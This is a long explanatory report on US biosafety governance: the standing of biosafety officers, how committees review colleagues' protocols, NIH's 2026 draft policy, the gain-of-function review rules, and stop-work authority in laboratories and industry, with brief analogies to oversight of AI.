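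The respondents were also volunteers. The surveys went to people affiliated with ABSA International, the profession's association, and to the contacts that biosafety committees had listed with NIH. Only about 57 percent of the 2024 respondents worked at academic institutions. Tran warns that people who had answered before were more likely to answer again, which would over-represent experienced officers. If more committee contacts with other main jobs replied in later years, that alone could have raised the part-time share. The surveys therefore show how their respondents have changed, but not how many US institutions lack a full-time officer.

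Education and pay also bear on officers' standing. The share of respondents with a doctorate rose from 26.8 percent in 2013 to 50.2 percent in 2024, so more officers now have the same degree as the scientists they inspect. In 2024 dollars, average income rose from $117,924 to $127,351 over the same period, but the difference is not statistically significant. Among otherwise similar respondents, those who managed more people earned more, while those who spent more of their time on biosafety earned slightly less.

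### Officers who soften their warnings

An officer may also avoid starting a dispute. Gillum and Vogel report that officers who raise concerns or question decisions can damage relationships within the institution, lose influence or get a reputation for being obstructive. Some soften a warning, delay it or keep it to themselves. If the concerns they do raise lead to no action, both officers and researchers may stop reporting problems.

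In the centrifuge case, an officer might write that the group "may wish to review" its procedure instead of stating that it is doing unapproved work. The vice president who reads that letter has no reason to intervene, and the inspection file does not show that anyone thought the matter serious.

Gillum and Vogel trace this behaviour to the institution's structure. They argue that reporting lines determine whether officers can reach senior leaders and get resources, and that authority determines whether their advice changes a decision. Participants in their discussions remarked that it is easier to call for a better safety culture than to change reporting lines or authority. The white paper recommends that officers have clear authority and enough independence from competing pressures, but it does not specify which office they should report to.

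The white paper's evidence comes from within the profession. The project behind it included a national survey of biosafety professionals, workshops for practitioners, policy discussions in Washington and a two-day meeting at Arizona State University in March 2026. Officers are well placed to know when they have held back a warning, because withheld warnings leave no record. But they also have an interest in their profession gaining authority. The white paper does not estimate how often officers soften warnings, nor does it compare institutions with different reporting lines.

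It is also not independent of the other sources on the profession. Tran took part in the Arizona meeting and used survey data that Gillum and others had collected. Another participant, Joshua Turse, is secretary of ABSA International, which had sent NIH its own requests three days before the meeting.

### What NIH's draft policy would change

NIH's draft biosafety policy of August 19, 2026, is still open for comment, and a final version would take effect six months after publication. The policy would also cover biomedical research funded by others at any institution that receives NIH funding. The table compares the current rules with the draft, using NIH's comparison for most rows.

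| Subject | Current NIH Guidelines | Draft policy |
|---|---|---|
| What the institution files | Registration of its committee, updated every year | A written assurance of compliance, which NIH approves for up to four years |
| When an officer is mandatory | Level 3 or 4, gene drive organisms, or volumes above ten litres | Level 3 or 4, or gene drive organisms |
| Who can approve research locally | The committee, with no delegation | One member or a small group for listed types of lower-risk work, otherwise the committee |
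| Lowering a project's containment | NIH approval in every case | Committee approval for agents of moderate hazard, NIH approval for first requests involving more dangerous ones |
| Reporting to NIH | Within 30 days, or immediately for certain exposures | Notice within 24 hours for listed incidents and violations, then a full report within 30 days |

Under the draft policy, an institution's assurance would have to set out its "lines of authority and responsibility" for running the biosafety programme and complying with the policy. It would also name the biosafety officer, if there is one, and link to the institution's published procedures. No covered research could go ahead until NIH had approved the assurance, and NIH could later restrict or withdraw its approval. This would make it harder for a university to leave its safety office's powers as unclear as UCLA did. But the draft has no standard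 for judging a reporting line, so an institution could comply by accurately describing a weak one.

The officer would investigate incidents, advise researchers, check that laboratories keep to the conditions of their approvals, and report significant problems to the committee and the institution. An institution without an officer would have to assign these duties to another official. That would help at places that work only at lower containment levels, though the official might have little time for them. The draft does not give the officer a separate way to report a dispute to NIH. It mentions the officer submitting only requests about containment levels, including requests to lower them, and the committee's chair could submit these too.

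Faster reporting might help the officer more than the job description. If the committee decided that the centrifuge work lacked approval, the institution would have to notify NIH within 24 hours and later publish a report. A vice president would then find it much harder to drop the matter. The same rule could make an officer more hesitant to call something a violation, since doing so would now have public consequences. NIH proposes a separate, confidential system for near misses, and promises not to use these voluntary reports for enforcement unless someone was infected or the material escaped into the environment.

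NIH considered more than two hundred comments while preparing the draft. In its submission of March 16, ABSA International (2026) asked for wider coverage of hazards, lighter review of low-risk work, a clear definition of the officer's role and no requirement for advanced degrees or credentials. The draft largely provides these. The association also asked NIH to set clear expectations for the authority and funding of biosafety oversight, comparable to those for the committees that oversee research on people and animals. NIH says it wants consistency with those committees, but the draft sets no level of staffing or funding. ABSA International also asked that reporting to NIH depend on risk, but the draft would require a report of any compliance violation, even at Level 1.

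An appendix to the submission collects anonymous comments from the association's surveys. One commenter noticed that almost all the biosafety professionals who responded to NIH spoke for themselves and not for their institutions, and took this as a sign that university leaders were not engaged. Another wanted the law to include a rule, absent from the draft, that would stop an institution from declaring a facility safe over its own officer's objection, so that work could resume after a major breach only with outside approval.

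### Closer to the president or closer to the bench

Moving officers up the organisation chart could take them further from the laboratories. An officer who reports to a vice president may spend the day in meetings and rely on inspection summaries. Gillum and Vogel give some support to this worry, arguing that knowledge of a particular organism, method or group loses detail as it passes up to people who work with standard categories. They think much of the risk arises between formal reviews, when a group scales up an experiment or a new student takes over.

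Eastern's dispute over laboratory doors supports the same conclusion. The biosafety officers lost their rule even though their chief headed the biosafety committee, while the health physicists, who visited far more often, kept theirs.

Gillum and Vogel accept that officers without formal authority can shape decisions when researchers find them credible and practical, but argue that this influence is uneven and hard to sustain across a whole organisation. It depends on the officer who earned it, so it may disappear when that officer leaves or when a new professor arrives who has never dealt with the office.

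The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a reporting line does not determine how often inspectors visit a laboratory. A university can have its inspectors spend most of their week in laboratories and still let their director take an unresolved dispute to the president. This is easiest in an office with several people, because in a one-person office the same person has to attend the vice president's meetings and do the inspections.

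## How biosafety committees review their own colleagues

The institutional biosafety committee decides whether a project can start, whatever the biosafety officer's position in the organisation. The committee can refuse a leading researcher's project, which an officer usually cannot. But most of its members work for the same institution as the applicant, and many will be applicants themselves.

### One protocol from submission to renewal

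Suppose a professor at UMass Dartmouth, a public university, wants to use an engineered virus to carry a gene into mouse cells at Biosafety Level 2. Under the university's *Roles & Responsibilities*, she registers the project before starting work or buying the material. The registration covers the procedures, rooms, containment and staff training. In Undark's *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022), Zach Adelman, a geneticist who chaired Virginia Tech's committee, describes protocols of 50 to 100 pages.

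The biosafety officer reads the registration first, determines the containment level under federal guidance and recommends changes. The chair decides whether the project needs a full meeting and assigns it to particular members, who assess the risks and form a preliminary view. At Virginia Tech, Adelman looked for members who knew the field. If nobody on campus had worked with the pathogen, he asked someone at another institution.

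At the meeting, the assigned reviewer leads the discussion and the members vote. Under UMass Dartmouth's rules, approval requires a majority, not a consensus, and dissent is considered "healthy and expected". If a protocol falls short, members are supposed to look for specific changes that would make it approvable, so outright refusals should be rare even on a strict committee.

Approval typically lasts three years. While it is in force, the professor needs the committee's permission to add a new agent or make any other change that could alter the risk. She applies for renewal 60 days before the approval expires, and she must stop work if it lapses.

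The senior administrator in charge of the programme can halt a project that the committee has approved, but cannot approve a project without the committee's approval. A professor therefore cannot get a refusal reversed by appealing to friends in the administration. But the administrator also appoints and removes the committee's members, and investigates complaints of undue pressure on them.

### Outside members and conflicts of interest

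NIH requires a biosafety committee to have at least five members, two of whom must have no other connection with the institution and represent the surrounding community. According to CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, the committee must also include or have access to experts on particular kinds of work, such as human gene therapy and the containment of plants and animals.

On a committee of the minimum size, the three insiders can outvote the two outsiders. Undark found that the outsiders are often scientists or biosafety professionals themselves. Their expertise can make them more useful. At a Columbia University meeting that Undark observed, a community member with experience in clinical research questioned whether a laboratory that wanted to study both SARS and MERS coronaviruses had adequate procedures for keeping them apart. A neighbour without that background might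 not have thought to ask. But an outsider from the same profession is less likely to question what the profession takes for granted. Adelman doubted that any committee achieves the public participation NIH had in mind.

The rule on conflicts of interest is narrow. NIH's *Tool for the Self-Assessment of the Institutional Biosafety Committee* (2009) describes it as covering projects in which a member has a personal or financial interest. At UMass Dartmouth, members identify their own conflicts and stay out of the discussion and the vote, except to answer the committee's questions. The rule should exclude a co-investigator or someone with shares in the sponsor, but it is less likely to exclude a friend from the same department or a member whose own protocol the applicant will review next month. A small university that excluded all of these people might not have enough qualified members left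 to vote.

### Reasons to expect deference

Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University who has long criticised US biosafety policy, told Undark that the system has an "inherent, built-in conflict of interest", because the institution that will do the research also judges whether it is safe. Ebright had served on his own university's committee for 20 years and thought that committee worked well.

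The conflict also affects individual members, who will keep working with the applicant after the vote and may need the applicant's support for a promotion or a joint grant. A member who insists on expensive changes may expect the applicant to do the same when reviewing the member's next protocol. Review groups inside AI companies may face similar pressures, since their members also share an employer with the people whose work they assess.

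Reviewers also depend on the applicant's knowledge. A committee of biologists knows much more about a virus than the UCLA safety staff knew about tert-butyllithium, but the applicant may be the only person on campus who has worked with the strain she proposes to use. She also writes the description that the committee assesses. If she leaves out a hazardous step because it seems routine to her, her colleagues may not notice.

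According to NIH, many universities count work on a biosafety committee towards the service they expect of candidates for promotion and tenure. But members earn this credit whether or not they ever challenge a senior colleague who will later vote on their promotion.

These are reasons members might defer to senior colleagues, but they don't show that members actually do. Finding out would require comparing how committees treat senior and junior applicants with similar projects. The available observations are much more limited than that.

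The most direct example is Adelman's experience at Virginia Tech, where NIH found that the biosafety committee was not working properly and made it re-evaluate all the relevant research on campus. Investigators there had been used to "minimal review, rubber-stamping". Adelman later became chair while he was seeking tenure, which required the approval of senior colleagues. This evidently put him under pressure, but by his own account he resisted it. He sometimes had to tell senior researchers that their work was not good enough, and some of these exchanges became confrontational. He concluded that committees can be effective with a committed chair and strong university support.

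A reporter from Undark also watched three committee meetings in New York and found the discussions brisk. At New York Medical College, members debated whether a study belonged at Level 1 or Level 2. At NYU Langone, they considered whether a laboratory's precautions were adequate for a strain of the Covid-19 virus adapted to infect mice. These members scrutinized the projects, but they knew a reporter was present, and committees that never admit visitors may behave differently. NYU Langone held its meeting online but made the reporter watch from a conference room with a press officer and someone from the legal department.

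### Committees that had not met

The largest check on whether committees review anything at all began in January 2004. Edward Hammond, director of the Sunshine Project, a group that campaigned against biological weapons, faxed 390 committees to ask for the minutes of their last two meetings. NIH rules entitled any member of the public to see these minutes.

*Biosafety Committees Come Under Scrutiny* (Field, 2005), an article in the Chronicle of Higher Education, reported that 82 percent of public universities, 79 percent of private ones and 45 percent of biotechnology companies eventually replied. Only two-thirds of the public universities and 57 percent of the private ones produced minutes that showed the committee reviewing protocols.

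Some of the others had reviewed projects without meeting. The Medical College of Wisconsin said its committee had reviewed 222 protocols in three and a half years, but could document this only with approval letters. Rockefeller University counted 161 protocols and one set of minutes. Several universities had reviewed protocols by email, and NIH's rules did not specify how a committee should meet. In May 2004, four months after Hammond's first faxes, NIH sent the committees a memo, Patterson (2004), *Minutes of Institutional Biosafety Committee Meetings*. Tulane and Rockefeller told Field that their committees began to meet in person after NIH issued its guidance.

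Hammond (2007), in *Written Testimony of Edward Hammond*, told Congress about other universities where nobody had reviewed the experiments or one person had reviewed them alone. Utah State University said that its committee had approved at least 48 protocols before anyone organised the committee, and its first meeting was an emergency session after Hammond asked for minutes. The University of Georgia's committee had not reviewed experiments at a federal laboratory that recreated major genes of the 1918 influenza virus, although it was responsible for doing so, and it apparently did not meet until March 2006. At North Carolina State University, the chair, a junior faculty member, had approved every protocol of the previous year by himself.

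Neither Field nor Hammond gives a total for committees that had never met. The survey therefore shows that many universities could not prove they had reviewed their research and that some had not reviewed it, but it doesn't show how many had not.

In 2006 the Sunshine Project (2006) surveyed the committees again, this time asking for three years of minutes, and threatened to report to NIH any that did not reply. Hammond and Margaret Race, an ecologist at the SETI Institute, picked 100 institutions with laboratories at Level 3 or above and checked their minutes against public databases of federal grants.

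| Share of Level 3 grants whose review appeared in the minutes | Institutions |
|---|---|
| All | 2 |
| At least half, but not all | 11 |
| Some, but less than half | 28 |
| None | 27 |
| No such grants in the databases | 32 |

Hammond told Congress that full verification was impossible in 98 percent of cases. That figure includes the 32 institutions that had no grants to verify. Of the other 68, two had a complete match and 27, or about 40 percent, had no match.

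Even the corrected figures probably overstate how much research escaped review. Only 27 of the 100 institutions routinely named the organisms in their minutes, so Hammond and Race could have missed reviews that took place. A third of the committees handled only engineered genetic material, so grants for work on unmodified pathogens would not have appeared in their minutes. Hammond was also campaigning for stricter rules, although his records requests later exposed unreported infections at Texas A&M University.

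Race drew a similar conclusion from several years of survey data. In a talk at Stanford, she described "serious ongoing problems" and called for the system to be improved or replaced immediately, according to CISAC's *Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2008).

A committee that did meet could still make a serious mistake. Hammond reports that the University of Wisconsin's committee approved work with complete genetic copies of the Ebola virus at Level 3, although NIH's rules required Level 4. NIH, which was funding the research, did not notice. The committee's members may have deferred to the investigator or misread the rules.

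NIH almost never suspended funding over such failures. Field found one case in about thirty years, involving a professor who had taken a gene-therapy study abroad to avoid review. In November 2006, Hammond complained to NIH about 40 private-sector committees that would not release minutes. By September 2007, eight had provided some minutes and 17 had withdrawn from NIH's register.

Later checks have been smaller or have relied on institutions' own reports. Undark describes surveys of hundreds of committees in 2002, 2007 and 2010. Many committees said that they did not train their members or that they approved some research without the full committee. In 2010, nearly 30 institutions had no formal process to ensure that relevant experiments reached the committee. In late 2021, Undark asked eight New York institutions for minutes. None had supplied any after six weeks, and only four had done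 so shortly before the article was published. An NIH official told Undark that the agency did not audit committees because this was not its role as a funder.

More recent evidence suggests that some institutions do more than the rules require. Gillum, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps*, surveyed biosafety professionals about research that someone could misuse to cause serious harm. About 52 percent of those at academic institutions said their workplace also reviewed experiments that the federal policy on such research did not cover. The survey relied on staff's own reports and did not show how thorough the reviews were.

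### What a low refusal rate would mean

NIH requires institutions to post the approved minutes of every biosafety committee meeting held on or after June 1, 2025, according to CITI Program, so anyone can now look through them for evidence of how committees review colleagues. Institutions may first remove private or proprietary information. NIH also publishes each committee's membership, so readers can check who was reviewing whom. Earlier minutes remain available on request. The advocacy group U.S. Right to Know obtained some through freedom of information requests and includes them in its online collection, *Institutional Biosafety Committee (IBC) meeting minutes*.

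It is hard to find an analysis of the newly posted minutes that gives figures for refusals, required changes and time spent on each project. Such figures would be useful but easy to misread. If a committee approved all 100 protocols it received in a year, a critic would call it a rubber stamp. Its chair might reply that the officer and reviewers had already corrected 60 of them, in some cases by raising the containment level, and that nothing unacceptable was left when members voted.

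The chair's reply is plausible, because the officer's review comes before the meeting and the rules steer members towards changes. Colleagues are also well placed to suggest good changes, since someone who has grown the same virus knows where a procedure tends to go wrong. An applicant may also accept a suggestion more readily from a fellow scientist. W. Emmett Barkley, then director of laboratory safety at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, told Field that scientists took a real part in assessing biosafety under the existing system, and that a regulation might make them less open.

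Minutes alone cannot show whether committees correct their colleagues' protocols or defer to rank, because they usually begin after the officer's corrections. A researcher would need the first version of each protocol, the correspondence with the officer and the version the committee approved. If committees are correcting protocols, the most hazardous projects should change the most. If members defer to rank, tenured and well-funded applicants should have to make fewer changes than junior applicants with equally hazardous projects.

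That comparison has a weakness, because experienced investigators may write better protocols. To allow for this, a researcher could remove the names from the approved protocols and send them to reviewers at other institutions. If those reviewers found more uncorrected faults in the protocols of senior investigators, deference would be the more likely explanation. The researcher could also check whether the approved laboratories later had accidents, although serious accidents are too rare to be much help in judging any one committee.

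NIH's draft biosafety policy could make the minutes less informative, because fewer lower-risk projects would go to a full meeting.

### A second panel for the most dangerous research

A new federal policy adds another layer of review. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on July 20, bars federal agencies from funding dangerous gain-of-function research. This is work that makes a biological agent more harmful in specified ways, such as by helping it spread or resist treatment, and that could have serious consequences for society. Research that might produce such a result can still receive funding after review. Under NIH's notice to grant recipients, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects already flagged as potentially dangerous remain paused until the agency sets its own requirements. Its guidance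 is due by mid-November.

Review starts with the principal investigator, who must state in writing whether a proposal meets the definition. If it might, an institutional review entity of at least five people with expertise in the life sciences analyses the risks and benefits, and later helps prepare a plan to reduce the risks. The entity checks at least once a year that the investigator is following the plan. Members may not review research in which they have a conflict of interest.

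One part of the policy requires a review entity only at institutions whose federally funded research could become dangerous in this way, but another requires one by mid-January 2027 at every institution that receives federal money for life sciences. Agencies will have to resolve this discrepancy in their guidance.

The new panel does little by itself to reduce deference. Its members can all be the applicant's colleagues, since the policy only encourages institutions to include people from the local community, whereas a biosafety committee must have two outsiders. The panel also prepares its assessment "in conjunction with" the investigator. This makes sense for getting the technical details right, but it makes the reviewers partly responsible for a document they are supposed to judge.

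The more important change is the federal review above the local panel. A single independent body, whose members must also be free of conflicts of interest, will examine each potentially dangerous project an agency is considering funding and advise the agency what to do. The body will include biologists and specialists in biosafety, ethics, law enforcement and national security. A local panel that is lenient with a colleague will therefore have to defend its assessment to people who do not work with the applicant.

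An investigator could avoid this by stating that a project carries no such risk. The policy therefore requires funding agencies to look for risky projects that investigators have not identified, and it allows the independent body to audit up to 25 percent of the negative statements each year. How well these checks work will depend largely on how many statements the body audits.

If an investigator breaks the rules, the government may hold the institution responsible, end its current funding and bar it from federal life sciences money for up to five years. Committee members could then lose their own grants for being lenient with a colleague. This risk gives them a reason to be strict, but it also gives everyone at the institution a reason to decide that a borderline project falls outside the definition of regulated research.

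### Reviewers who are not colleagues

An institution can also hire a company to run its committee. By 2022, three such companies together ran more than 1,000 committees, according to Undark, mostly for biotechnology firms and for clinics testing gene therapies and similar treatments. One of the three, Clinical Biosafety Services, charged about $6,000 a year and paid committee members around $150 a meeting. Another, Advarra, used a core group of experts who each served on hundreds of committees. It added local community members at short notice and aimed to review a proposal within six business days.

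These experts do not share a department with the applicant or expect the applicant to review their next experiment. But the applicant's employer pays the company and can take its business elsewhere, so a company known for refusing projects might lose clients. Daniel Eisenman, who ran Advarra's biosafety services, replied that the company's pay did not depend on the decision and that a reputation for rubber-stamping would hurt it. He also claimed that its oversight was at least as good as a university's, but he has an obvious interest in saying so, and Undark cites no comparison of the two. David Gillum accepted that such committees met NIH's requirements but wondered whether they truly represented the institution and the community. NIH's list of meetings shows that it heard from Advarra and two other companies in the field, Sabai and WCG Clinical, while preparing its new policy.

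In Boston, any project at Biosafety Level 3 or 4 needs approval from both the institution's own committee and an independent one convened by the city's public health commission. The independent committee's reviewers are neither the applicant's colleagues nor paid by the applicant's employer for their approval. Kate Mellouk, who oversaw research compliance at Boston University, told Undark that the extra review could delay research and did not necessarily make anyone safer. The commission replied that its involvement, including its laboratory inspections, provided assurance that federal oversight alone could not. Neither offered figures.

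## Who can order work to stop in laboratories and in industry

A biosafety committee decides whether a project can start, but some hazards appear only once the work is under way. For example, a biosafety officer might find a group concentrating a virus in a centrifuge, a step missing from its registration. If she suspects that the machine is releasing droplets into the room, she may want it switched off that afternoon. Whether she can order this depends on the kind of power her university has given her.

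### Five features of a stop power

Stop-work authority is the power to halt an activity on safety grounds until someone clears it to resume. The rules that grant it differ in five ways:

- who may use it
- what has to happen before they can use it
- whether the work stops at once or the order is only a recommendation
- who can lift the order
- what protects the person who gave it

An order to stop work achieves little if the investigator can lift it as soon as the officer leaves, and people who expect to lose their jobs for using a power may never use it. The same five questions apply to the power to delay an AI model.

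### Stop orders at universities

Ohio State University's *Biohazard Violation* lets the biosafety officer order work to stop, but only after several other steps have failed. The department chair hears about a suspected violation first. If it is significant or repeated, or if someone has been injured or exposed, the university's research compliance office convenes a group that includes the chair, the biosafety officer and the heads of the committees that oversee the research. The chair must report to this group within a week, or within 24 hours in an emergency. If the problem remains, the compliance office investigates with the officer and the committee heads, and the researcher gets a memo listing the necessary corrections. The officer can issue a stop-work order if the researcher then fails to make all of them.

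Even at that stage, the officer issues the order "in cooperation with" the compliance office and the committee heads, and the policy does not specify what happens if one of them disagrees. The university may also lock the investigator out of the laboratory and consider withdrawing research funds. The investigator can appeal to the committee that oversees the work and then to a coordinating committee, which consults recognised experts. The vice president for research makes the final decision. The policy does not specify whether work stays stopped during an appeal, and it does not protect the officer from retaliation.

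Under Ohio State's policy, anything that could injure someone "must be dealt with immediately", but the policy does not name anyone who may halt the work on the spot. Most groups would probably stop work if the biosafety officer asked, but the officer needs formal authority to stop a group that refuses.

The University of Pittsburgh's guideline on biosafety responsibilities does not list stopping work among the biosafety officer's duties. After an accident, the officer sends recommendations to the laboratory's management and to a biohazards committee, which also mediates disputes over how people handle dangerous material. If an investigator rejects the officer's advice, the dispute could therefore go to the committee. The officer also approves containment equipment, which may let the officer block work before it begins, but the guideline does not mention withdrawing that approval later.

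Other universities give the power to stop work to someone more senior, such as the administrator in charge of the biosafety programme at UMass Dartmouth. This person has enough rank to stand up to a professor but is unlikely to be in the laboratory when something goes wrong, such as a centrifuge leak.

At UCLA, the safety office's managers disagreed about whether inspectors could shut down a laboratory. An inspector who has heard both views is unlikely to shut down the laboratory of a professor with an endowed chair. A federal rule clearly gives everyone in a laboratory the right to stop work on their own, but it applies only at US Department of Energy sites.

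### How Eastern negotiated its sanctions

Eastern's list of sanctions resulted from its settlement with the Environmental Protection Agency, which required a description of "potential consequences for departure from specified operating procedures". The agency usually expects compliance within six to twelve months, but it gave Eastern five years, partly because it hoped other universities would copy the result.

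The first version of the consequences was two pages long and went through with little debate. The final version was twelve pages long and took hundreds of hours of negotiation, which Huising and Silbey observed. Four groups had to agree on it: the academic leadership, the university's attorney, the safety staff, and the faculty and managers who ran the laboratories. They mostly added qualifications and guiding principles, the first of which was that no incident carried a "mandatory sentence".

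Under the catalogue, a minor incident is unintentional and isolated, and poses no immediate risk. A moderately serious incident involves some repetition or a moderate immediate risk. The university can suspend a laboratory's activities only if an incident is at least this serious. Very serious incidents include persistent failures, intentional violations, and single events that cause or threaten significant harm. The department's safety committee, which can include the investigator's colleagues, decides which category applies.

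A facilities coordinator on the planning group acted out how he expected this to work. A safety representative raises a problem, and the principal investigator replies, "don't bother me." The department's coordinator and then the department head try and get the same response, so the matter goes to the departmental committee, which the facilities coordinator called "all powerful". Huising and Silbey took this as irony, since the committee consisted of faculty who did not want to be bothered either.

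The planners also argued about written records. People from the laboratories wanted none for minor lapses. One participant objected that five different people could then give someone an oral warning for the same fault, and the person would never have to fix it because nobody would know it was a repeat offence. The laboratories largely got their way. A minor incident leads to a discussion and perhaps an oral warning, without a written record, and the weekly checks by each laboratory's safety representative stay out of the university's database. But repetition can make an incident moderately serious, so missing records make it harder to justify a suspension later.

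At one point the attorney edited the planners' finished draft. Most of her changes were grammatical, but they offended the group so much that its members stopped taking part for a long time. An associate dean warned the safety office's leaders about low morale, and the members asked for full minutes and recorded votes. The university could not finish the system without them, so they had considerable power over rules that would bind their own laboratories.

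Eventually, every investigator had to sign a statement of responsibilities and complete safety training, and inspectors visited each laboratory twice a year. An outside audit found that the system was fully compliant on paper, but that many faculty members and some administrators knew little about it. The safety staff had held a practice audit beforehand and deliberately picked people they expected to do badly, partly to make the real auditors less likely to interview those people.

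Stronger sanctions remained rare. The head of radiation protection could recall only three incidents in more than 25 years that had reached the university-wide committee. In one, a scientist had broken rules on purpose and said so in an email, and the president recommended dismissal. Huising and Silbey conclude that laboratories became safer because the support staff around uncooperative scientists dealt with problems themselves, and that the scientists' accountability may be an illusion. Their fieldwork gives good grounds for the conclusion about accountability, but the article does not compare accidents or violations before and after the new system, so it cannot show how much safer the laboratories became.

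### Stop-work authority in industry

Oil and gas companies drilling in US federal waters must let anyone on a platform stop dangerous work. This stop-work authority is one of the most common elements of offshore safety rules around the world, according to Ken Hurwitz in Offshore magazine. Reuters Events' *Personnel to get stop-work authority under strengthened SEMS II* reports that the US regulator added it in 2013, and that the regulator's director said the rule would strengthen the industry's safety culture.

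Under the rule, as reproduced in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), companies must give all personnel the authority and responsibility, "without fear of reprisal", to stop work that creates an imminent danger. An imminent danger is a condition that could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious physical harm or significant environmental damage. Anyone told to stop must do so immediately, and the person in charge of the job must see that the work stops in an orderly way. Work resumes when the one person on the facility with "ultimate work authority" decides that the danger is over or never existed, and that decision must be recorded in writing.

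A drilling worker can therefore stop a job alone but cannot prevent a manager from restarting it. The United Steelworkers union wants workers to have stronger authority. *Bargaining for Stop Work Authority to Prevent Injuries and Save Lives* (Sallman and Engler, 2022), a guide for the union, defines the authority as a right to halt work until the hazard has been "thoroughly investigated and abated". Under the offshore rule, a manager who concludes that there is no imminent danger can restart the job without an investigation. The guide's model is a procedure that a union local and Shell's managers developed at a refinery and chemical plant in Norco, Louisiana.

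The Department of Energy's *Chronic Beryllium Disease Prevention Program; Worker Safety and Health Program* (2006) set safety rules for contractors at its sites from February 2007. It is relevant to biology because some of those sites have biological laboratories. The rule's text, reproduced in FindLaw's *Management responsibilities and worker rights and responsibilities*, allows workers to refuse a task if they reasonably believe that it poses an imminent risk of death or serious harm to them and that there is no time to go through normal channels. They may also stop work if they discover that employees face "imminently dangerous conditions or other serious hazards".

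Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which works under contract to the Department of Energy, has its own biosafety committee and has had a *Biosafety Manual* since at least 2010. A technician there who sees a centrifuge leaking should be able to stop the work without waiting for the committee or the biosafety officer.

Workers must use the power "in a justifiable and responsible manner" and follow their employer's approved procedures. This discourages frivolous stops, but it may also make a junior worker wonder who will judge the decision afterwards. The Department of Energy poster that tells workers about the right, *Job safety and health* (2024), mentions only imminently dangerous conditions and leaves out "other serious hazards". Someone who knows the rule only from the poster may think the right is narrower than it is.

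| Feature | Ohio State | Eastern | US offshore rule | Energy Department rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may stop work | The biosafety officer, with the compliance office and committee heads | University bodies, after a departmental committee rates the incident | Anyone on the facility | Any worker |
| Trigger | Failure to make required corrections | A moderately or very serious incident | Imminent danger to people or the environment | Imminent danger or another serious hazard |
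| Effect | An order, open to appeal | Suspension after a decision | Immediate | Immediate, under the employer's procedures |
| Who can lift it | Not stated, though the vice president decides appeals | For moderately serious incidents, it ends once there is a correction plan or the plan is complete | The person with ultimate work authority | Left to the employer's procedures |
| Protection | None stated | None described | No reprisal | Procedures for reporting hazards without reprisal |

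The protection listed for the Energy Department comes from its own summary of employers' duties (Department of Energy, 2015). The universities' powers mainly penalize investigators who have broken the rules, while the industrial powers are meant to interrupt a danger before anyone has decided who is at fault. A university could have both kinds of power. An officer can stop a centrifuge for an hour to check its seals without accusing anyone of a violation, which gives the investigator less reason to fight the decision.

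### How often workers stop a job

Employees who have the authority to stop work often do not use it. In 2010, The RAD Group, a safety consultancy, surveyed more than 2,600 employees in 14 countries, many of them in oil and gas. According to Facilities Management Advisor, 97 percent said their company had given them stop-work authority. Yet they reported stepping in on only 39 percent of the unsafe operations they saw, and 20.7 percent of those attempts failed, so they stopped about 31 percent of the unsafe operations they saw.

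EHS Today's *A Study of Safety Intervention* reports that the most common reason people gave for usually staying silent, cited by 24.6 percent, was that the other person would become defensive or angry. This worry was realistic, because respondents said that 27 percent of their interventions had met with defensiveness. Another leading reason was that speaking up would make no difference. Few blamed their supervisors. The RAD Group concluded that workers do not know how to intervene well, but it advises companies on this problem and so has a commercial interest in the finding.

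These figures are respondents' own estimates of their behaviour, and they cover any unsafe act, not just imminent danger. They also can't show that stop-work authority is useless, because 97 percent of respondents had it, leaving almost nobody without it for comparison. The rate might have been even lower if nobody had the authority. The finding about supervisors is not universal. Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority* mentions a survey in which many employees feared retaliation for stopping work.

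*We can stop work, but then nothing gets done* (Weber, MacGregor and colleagues, 2018) reports on ten focus groups in which workers in the liquefied petroleum gas industry described a wider set of obstacles to stopping work. Whether people stopped depended on their surroundings as well as their own willingness. They worried about how others would react, whether anyone would believe them and whether their jobs were secure. A written policy helped because they could cite it as their reason. Focus groups can show that such obstacles exist, but not how often each one prevents a stop.

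Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021), in *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, found that repair crews at a water utility could stop work easily. During three months of fieldwork, a researcher rode along with six crews, ten operators in all. On more than half of the observed days, a crew stopped at least one job, usually by handing it to another crew. Operators who worked alone handed over all or part of almost half their jobs, for reasons such as needing a bigger crew, different equipment or more time than was left in the shift.

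The crews thought of these stops as choices about the best way to get a pipe repaired, not as safety decisions. Nobody made them justify stopping, and someone better equipped would come to finish the job. Formal rules had much less effect. Crews filled in safety checklists before hazardous jobs, but the researcher saw only one stop that matched a checklist requirement, when a job turned out to be inside a railway corridor and needed a rail observer. All but one of the crews considered some items on that day's checklists impossible to meet. Stopping over those items seemed pointless, because the next crew would face the same conditions.

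The study counts far more than emergency stops, so its figures are not comparable with the survey's 39 percent. It also covers a single organisation where operators said managers took their concerns seriously. Still, it suggests why stopping work may be harder in a laboratory. A repair crew can hand a burst pipe to colleagues, but a doctoral student halfway through an experiment often has nobody to take over. The decision to switch off a suspect centrifuge would be much easier if the safety office could lend the group a sealed one the same day.

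### When nobody has ever used the power

The university that Basbug and colleagues studied had no record of closing a laboratory over safety, and UCLA's safety director could not recall a shutdown either. The power to close laboratories probably had more effect at the first university, where investigators gave in when they received a letter threatening closure. At UCLA, the same lack of protective equipment recurred year after year, and nobody seems to have feared a shutdown.

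The dates on which inspectors found each fault and confirmed its repair would help show whether the threat of closure works, which a count of closures cannot. If it works, researchers should fix faults soon after a warning and keep them fixed. If nobody believes it, the same faults should reappear in report after report, with extended deadlines. The dates should be broken down by the investigator's funding and rank, because a threat that frightens a new assistant professor might not affect a star researcher.

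A university would also need to record proposed stops that a superior refused. If an officer asked three times to suspend a laboratory and the vice president refused each time, the official list of suspensions would be blank, just as it would be if every investigator had cooperated. The record should include requests that went no further than a phone call. It should also include informal pauses, such as an investigator agreeing to leave a machine off until an engineer has checked it, since these can be a sign that the power to stop work is effective without a formal order.

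Eastern's system would miss some of this evidence because it keeps no written record of minor incidents. The offshore rule produces a better record in one respect, because it requires a written decision for every restart. An inspector could count these decisions to estimate how often workers stop jobs. The rule also requires companies to keep records of their stop-work training for two years, but these show only that workers were told about their power to stop work.

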